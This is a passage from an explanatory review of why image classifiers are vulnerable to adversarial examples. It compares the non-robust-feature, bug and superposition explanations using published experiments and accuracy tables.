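On ImageNet, the most robust model in Bunzel's survey has a clean accuracy of 78.80 per cent and a robust accuracy of 62.12 per cent at 4/255. It uses MeanSparse, an operation added after adversarial training to suppress small variations in a network's features. The CIFAR-10 model that fell to 73.10 per cent also uses MeanSparse, and a third MeanSparse model, in RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking, dropped from 44.78 to 42.25 per cent under a stronger attack. The ImageNet model's robust accuracy may therefore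 also be a few points too high.

Wang (2024) reports in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* that a large vision transformer trained adversarially on DataComp-1B, a web-scale image collection, beat the previous ℓ∞ robustness record on ImageNet by 11.4 points under AutoAttack.

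## Evidence from image classifiers and rival explanations

In the patch model, Li and Li choose which features the data contain. The features in photographs aren't known in advance, so researchers have to infer them from trained networks. The main evidence that ordinary photographs contain useful non-robust features comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who altered standard image datasets and tested what new networks could learn from them.

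### Datasets with one kind of feature

To make a dataset of mainly robust features, they first trained a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer convolutional network) adversarially on CIFAR-10, with ℓ2 perturbations of length up to 0.5. They then made one new image for each training image x. They started from another training image, picked at random, and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until its representation (the values it produces in the network's last layer before the class scores) nearly matched that of x. They gave the new image the same label as x.

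Starting from a random image keeps out other features that could help a new network predict the label of x. The starting image still contains patterns that the robust network ignores, but these are unrelated to that label.

Ilyas and colleagues made a second dataset in the same way, using the representation of an ordinary network. Each image still looks like the one it started from, so most of the labels seem wrong to a person. The table gives the accuracy of new networks on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

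| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 length 0.25 | ℓ2 length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy against perturbations of length 0.25 from 4.49 to 48.20 per cent, although the new network was trained without attacks. Networks with other architectures showed the same pattern, so the images do more than encode the first network's weights.

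The new network is still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Against perturbations of length 0.25, its robust accuracy is 77.33 per cent on the constructed training images, 62.49 per cent on new images constructed in the same way, and about 48 per cent on ordinary test images. Some of the robustness therefore does not carry over to new images, and some is lost because constructed images differ from real ones.

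### Attacked images with new labels

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used adversarial examples as training data. For each image, they picked a target class, added a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5 so that an ordinary network predicted that class, and changed the label to match. They picked the target class at random in one version and always used the next class in the list in the other, where every cat picture was therefore labeled "deer". They then trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered, correctly labeled photographs.

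| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

(Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird".)

Guessing would give about 10 per cent accuracy. The pictures labelled "cat" show other things, so the networks must have learned to recognise cats from the small perturbations.

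In the version with random targets, the perturbation may also shift the robust features slightly towards the target class, and a new network could learn from that shift. Goh found that this "leakage" accounts for a small amount of test accuracy. The next-class version is a stronger test because it consistently pairs the robust features of one class with the label of the next, so a network that relied on them would call a real cat a deer. The new CIFAR-10 network gave the true class for 43.7 per cent of test images and the next class for only 16.2 per cent.

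When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, the result reversed. The new network classified 5.8 per cent of test images correctly and assigned 65.5 per cent to the next class. Perturbations of this size evidently carry little information about the target class unless the network used to compute them relies on non-robust features.

If two networks learn the same non-robust features, adversarial examples should transfer between them. Consistent with this, when Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images, the ones with higher test accuracy were also fooled more often by adversarial examples made for the original ResNet-50.

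Several research groups responded in the online journal *Distill*. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* reports that even the initially sceptical groups replicated and extended the findings. The 2026 study extends the claim to biomedical images, where it finds that useful non-robust features are ubiquitous.

### Overfitting, high dimension and too little data

The results from the relabelled images are hard to reconcile with the older idea that adversarial examples come from overfitting. If the perturbations exploited only accidents of one training set, a new network trained on the relabelled images would learn nothing that helped it classify new photographs.

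Another explanation is that for some high-dimensional data distributions, every decision boundary passes close to most inputs, so no classifier can be robust. Ilyas and colleagues reply that adversarial training produces reasonably robust classifiers for standard datasets. Such a limit on robustness may exist, but it cannot explain why ordinary networks are so much less robust than adversarially trained ones.

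The third explanation is a shortage of data. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues described a problem in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs on the order of √d examples, where d is the input dimension. This explanation is compatible with non-robust features, because a network that must ignore part of the information in each image will need more images. That fits the large gains that robust CIFAR-10 models have made with synthetic data.

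### Li and Li's tests on images

Li and Li used the same reconstruction method to follow what networks learn. They made non-robust-feature images with an ordinary network's representation and robust-feature images with an adversarially trained network's representation. They then measured how often each network gave a reconstructed image the label of the image it was made to match. Unlike Ilyas and colleagues, they used ℓ∞ perturbations, of up to 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

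| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Non-robust-feature images | Robust-feature images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.56% | 0.04% | 88.11% | 44.61% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 99.41% | 94.43% | 39.49% | 69.19% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 95.74% | 0.00% | 91.79% | 61.26% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 86.28% | 45.13% | 10.88% | 67.88% |
| SVHN, standard | 96.84% | 0.16% | 73.91% | 65.38% |
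| SVHN, adversarial | 91.99% | 58.55% | 35.50% | 77.04% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training cuts accuracy on the non-robust-feature images from 91.79 to 10.88 per cent, about the same as random guessing. Accuracy on the robust-feature images rises by only 6.6 points, compared with 11.7 on SVHN and 24.6 on MNIST.

The fall agrees with Theorem 4.4, in which adversarial training suppresses the non-robust features. The theorem about standard training fits less well, because it predicts that the patch model leaves the robust features almost unlearned, while the ordinary CIFAR-10 network still classifies 61.26 per cent of the robust-feature images correctly. That network seems to have learned both kinds of feature, as the patch network would with a plain ReLU. If so, adversarial training mostly removes non-robust features, which is closer to Allen-Zhu and Li's feature purification than to a switch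 from non-robust to robust features.

Li and Li also tested which features an attacker can exploit. Their attack changes a CIFAR-10 image by at most 8/255 to move its representation in a reference network towards that of a random image from a target class. The attack targets non-robust features if the reference network is an ordinary one, and robust features if it is adversarially trained. They then ran separately trained networks on the attacked images and counted how often these networks predicted the target class.

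| Network under attack | Features targeted | Cat to dog | Dog to cat | Car to plane | Plane to car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Non-robust | 71.41% | 80.36% | 54.08% | 76.74% |
| Standard | Robust | 11.30% | 9.58% | 1.24% | 2.63% |
| Adversarially trained | Non-robust | 9.60% | 15.16% | 0.34% | 0.40% |
| Adversarially trained | Robust | 19.38% | 26.00% | 2.64% | 1.96% |

(The discussion in the paper's appendix quotes the third row of figures where it means the second. The conclusion is the same with either row.)

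The ordinary network is far more vulnerable to the attack on non-robust features than to the one on robust features. The adversarially trained network resists both attacks fairly well, but is somewhat more vulnerable to the one on robust features.

### Features defined by another network

These tests are partly circular. In them, a non-robust feature is whatever an ordinary network responds to, and a robust feature is whatever an adversarially trained network responds to. An ordinary network should do well on images built to match an ordinary network's representation, whatever those images contain.

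The attack experiment has a similar problem. Adversarial training trains a network to keep its outputs stable under changes of up to 8/255, so an attacker limited to changes of that size probably cannot move its representation far. The low success rate may show only that the reference network is robust. The high success rate of the other attack shows that adversarial examples transfer between ordinary networks, which researchers already knew.

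The two representations also overlap. Judging by the 61.26 per cent figure, an ordinary network's last layer responds to robust features too. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* found that the features of adversarially trained networks are closely entangled with those of ordinary ones.

The relabelling experiment is less circular because a network only supplies the perturbations, and the test is whether a new network can classify real photographs. Success means that the perturbations carry information about the true classes, but it does not show what the features look like or whether they resemble those in the patch model. Li and Li's explanation of standard training requires the sum of cubed strengths to be larger for the non-robust features, but none of these experiments measures the strengths or counts the patches.

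### Features that help only one way of learning

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help a network however it learns. They compared supervised learning, which uses labels, with three methods that do not:

- contrastive learning, which trains a network to give altered copies of one image similar representations;
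- masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden parts of an image;
- diffusion, which trains it to remove added noise.

They trained networks by each method on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, both extracted from supervised networks. To measure how useful the learned representations were, they fitted a linear classifier to them and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached after training on the original images. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. Non-robust features extracted from the unsupervised networks did not transfer to other methods either.

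Adversarial examples followed the same pattern, transferring well between three supervised architectures but poorly between supervised and contrastive networks with the same architecture. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, much like a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to every training image of one class.

That conclusion depends on their stricter meaning of "useful". By the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, a feature only has to correlate with the label, and supervised training shows that these features do. An unsupervised network trains without labels, so it gets no signal that a faint pattern matters. Each image in the non-robust dataset is mostly the starting image, which has nothing to do with the label, so a network trained to fill in missing patches will mostly learn about the starting image. The low ratios may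 therefore reflect how faint the features are. But the result weakens a broad version of the claim, in which any network trained on photographs will learn the same non-robust features and so share the same adversarial examples.

### Adversarial examples that carry no data feature

Ilyas and colleagues never claimed that non-robust features cause all adversarial examples, and they mention a counterexample by Preetum Nakkiran. In his 2019 comment, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. The attack pushes the first network towards the target class while keeping the average prediction of the others at the original class. New networks trained on these examples did not learn to classify ordinary images.

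Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated this on CIFAR-10. Training on ordinary attacked images with new labels gave test accuracies of 62.0 per cent with random targets and 33.4 per cent with the next class as target. With Nakkiran's attack, these fell to 11.3 and 7.8 per cent, about the same as guessing. They call adversarial examples like Nakkiran's "adversarial bugs" because they exploit a blind spot specific to one set of weights.

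Random changes also affect the two kinds of adversarial example differently. Crawford and colleagues applied the flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts they had used in training. Afterwards, the network still predicted the target class for 95.1 per cent of ordinary adversarial examples. For those made with Nakkiran's attack, it returned to the original class 85.7 per cent of the time.

To find out how common bugs are in ordinary attacks, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and averaged their predictions. The measure for an attacked image is

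distance between the average predictions for the clean and the attacked image / typical distance between clean images of the two classes.

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities are the same. A value near 1 means the copies respond to the attacked image much as they would to a real image of the target class, and a value near 0 means they hardly respond to the attack.

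The table gives results for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. The last column is the share of successful attacks with a value below 0.10.

| Network | Budget | Accuracy under attack | Value below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Standard | 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5/255 | 78.8% | 42.8% |
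| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, nearly all successful attacks on the ordinary network also work on its copies. Bugs matter most at small budgets, where the attacker cannot change the data features enough. This favors the theory of non-robust features, since most of the evidence about image classifiers comes from budgets at which bugs are rare.

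However, the table shows only the weaknesses that a standard attack uses, which may not be all that exist. At 16/255, Nakkiran's attack still produced the target class on 98.1 per cent of images, so an attacker who could not use data features would have many bugs left to exploit.

The measure also equates transfer with data features, which is only roughly right. It counts a flaw that all five copies share because of their architecture as a data feature, and it counts an attack on a real but faint pattern that only one copy has learned as a bug. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs networks that learn similar decision boundaries, and that the two kinds of adversarial example probably form a continuum.

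Their best evidence that the two weaknesses are distinct comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low under small changes to the weights. At a budget of 1/255, it cut the share of attacks with a value below 0.01 from 23.1 to 0.5 per cent. But the smallest ℓ∞ change that altered the data features stayed at about 0.013 (3.3/255) on average, compared with 0.051 (13/255) for an adversarially trained network. So a method can remove many bugs and still leave the network just as dependent on non-robust features.

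### Why robust datasets do not replace adversarial training

The robust dataset of Ilyas and colleagues suggested that vulnerability lies largely in the data, so a network trained on the right images would be robust without adversarial training. This approach works only for small perturbations. When Crawford and colleagues rebuilt the dataset, standard training on it gave 42.2 per cent accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack at 3/255, compared with 3.7 per cent for the original images. At 8/255, accuracy fell to 2.0 per cent, whereas adversarial training gave 61.6 per cent.

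Li, Wang and colleagues had found a similar gap. Their supervised networks trained on robust datasets reached only 12.37 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, and a contrastive network reached 0.23 per cent. They inferred that robust features are not enough by themselves and that part of the vulnerability must come from the model.

Crawford and colleagues found that bugs explain little of that part. At 8/255, only 9.6 per cent of successful attacks on the network trained on the robust dataset had a value below 0.10. The rest changed data features, so the network must have learned non-robust features from images that supposedly contained few of them. As a check, they used this network's representation to build another dataset. The new images looked like their starting images, as they do when the representation comes from an ordinary network.

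Their explanation is that a robust feature can consist of many non-robust ones. A large shape in an image contains edges and textures, and a new network under standard training can use any of them. Matching a robust network's representation ensures that the shape is present, but the new network need not recognise it by its robust parts.

In the patch model, each feature has its own coordinate, so the features don't overlap in this way. Erasing every v leaves u intact, and a network trained on the result has only u to learn. If Crawford and colleagues are right, nobody can separate the features of photographs so cleanly, and whether a feature is robust depends partly on how the network computes it.

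### Interference between features

Another explanation is based on how networks represent features internally. Many researchers who study this think of a feature as a direction in a hidden layer, with a strength that depends on the input. A layer with n dimensions can have at most n directions at right angles to one another. If only a few features are active in any one input, a network can store many more than n by using directions that overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, meaning that activating one feature also changes the reading of others.

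Suppose a layer of 400 numbers holds 1,000 features in random directions. Two features typically have a cosine of about 0.05. Ten active features of strength 1 typically shift the reading of another feature by about 0.16. But an attacker who moves all 999 other features by 0.05 each, always in the harmful direction, shifts it by about 2. The linear score at the start was fragile for the same reason, because many small changes in the harmful direction add up to a large one.

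A smaller example shows how this differs from relying on faint signals. An input has four numbers, one for each of four classes, and its true class is the one with the largest number. A network must compress the four numbers into two, and does so by giving the classes the directions right, up, left and down. Its scores are then

z_1 = x_1 − x_3, z_2 = x_2 − x_4, z_3 = x_3 − x_1, z_4 = x_4 − x_2.

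These scores work well as long as opposite classes rarely both have large numbers. On the input (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), class 1 scores 0.5 and class 2 scores 0. An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.2 can turn this input into (0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.3). Class 1 still has the largest number, but it now scores 0.1 and class 2 scores 0.4. Part of the change in scores came from raising the number for class 3 and lowering the one for class 4, neither of which should affect a choice between classes 1 and 2.

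The compressed network has a flip radius of 0.125 on this input. A network that kept all four numbers would have a flip radius of 0.25, the best possible. The data therefore allow a more robust classifier, and compression alone halves the robustness.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied larger versions of this task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They proved that the most effective ℓ2 perturbation changes each input number in proportion to the overlap between its class's direction and the target class's direction minus the original class's direction. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best perturbation depends only on the signs of these overlaps, as it does for any linear score. The perturbations found by projected gradient descent had an average cosine with the predicted ℓ2 perturbation of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92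 for ninety classes in thirty dimensions, compared with about zero for random perturbations.

They also varied the correlations in the data, which influence how a network arranges its features. As separately trained networks came to share the same arrangement, the transfer rate of attacks rose from 5 to 98 per cent. For images, they trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the class scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other datasets, and report that successful attacks also show the predicted structure. They describe superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability. The model of Tsipras and colleagues confirms that it is not necessary, since their linear classifier is fragile without any hidden layer.

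Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. The rarer the features were, the more of them a network packed into each dimension, and the more an ℓ2 attack could distort its output. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability when the network stored features in opposite pairs.

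Adversarial training also reduced superposition. When features were equally rare, the robust networks stored fewer of them per dimension, and the features in non-robust networks interfered with one another about twice as much on average. Many of the robust networks were more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

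Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders as an indirect measure. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a layer's values from a small number of learned directions. The autoencoders worked better on ResNet-18 networks that had stronger adversarial training on ImageNet. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, and say they can think of no other explanation.

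The theory of non-robust features offers a rival explanation. If adversarial training makes a network drop many faint features, as soft-thresholding does, fewer features remain and they are easier to reconstruct. Greater robustness would then reduce superposition, rather than result from its reduction. The low amplitude that *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* attributes to non-robust features would fit this explanation. A decisive test would change the amount of superposition in a real network and measure whether its robustness changes, but Gorton and Lewis know of no method for doing so.

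### Predictions that could separate the accounts

The relabelling experiment rules out bugs as the only cause, but it may not distinguish non-robust features from superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that attacks on a network with superposition also carry useful information, and the four-class example supports this. An ℓ∞ attack towards class 2 changes different numbers depending on the original class. On average across the other three classes, it raises x_2, lowers x_4 and leaves x_1 and x_3 unchanged. A new classifier that weights each number by this average shift would score class 2 by x_2 − x_4, as the compressed network does. It would do well on clean data despite being trained only on attacked inputs with the wrong labels.

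The two theories predict different effects from widening the network while keeping the data the same. If superposition is the cause, a wider layer should increase the flip radius, as it does in the four-class example. If the cause is useful but faint signals in the data, extra width should not help, because standard training will still use those signals. In the data model of Tsipras and colleagues, no classifier of any size can have both nearly perfect accuracy and robustness.

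CIFAR-10 provides a partial test of the superposition explanation. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions, more than enough to keep ten classes apart, yet ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have almost no robust accuracy at 8/255. Interference between the classes in that layer is therefore unlikely to be the cause. Superposition of the many features in earlier layers could still explain the result, but this is harder to check because nobody has a full list of those features.

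Attack transfer between networks offers a second test of the two explanations. Suppose two networks trained on the same data use the same signals but arrange their features differently. Superposition predicts that attacks will transfer poorly between them, while the theory of non-robust features predicts that they will transfer well. Attacks do transfer poorly between supervised and contrastive networks, but this does not settle the question, because networks that learn in different ways may differ both in the signals they use and in how they arrange their features.

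Only the bug explanation predicts adversarial examples that fail on a retrained copy of the same network, stop working after a slight crop or rotation, and are useless for training a new network. All three effects occur, but mostly at perturbation budgets well below 8/255 unless the attacker deliberately crafts examples that don't transfer to other networks.
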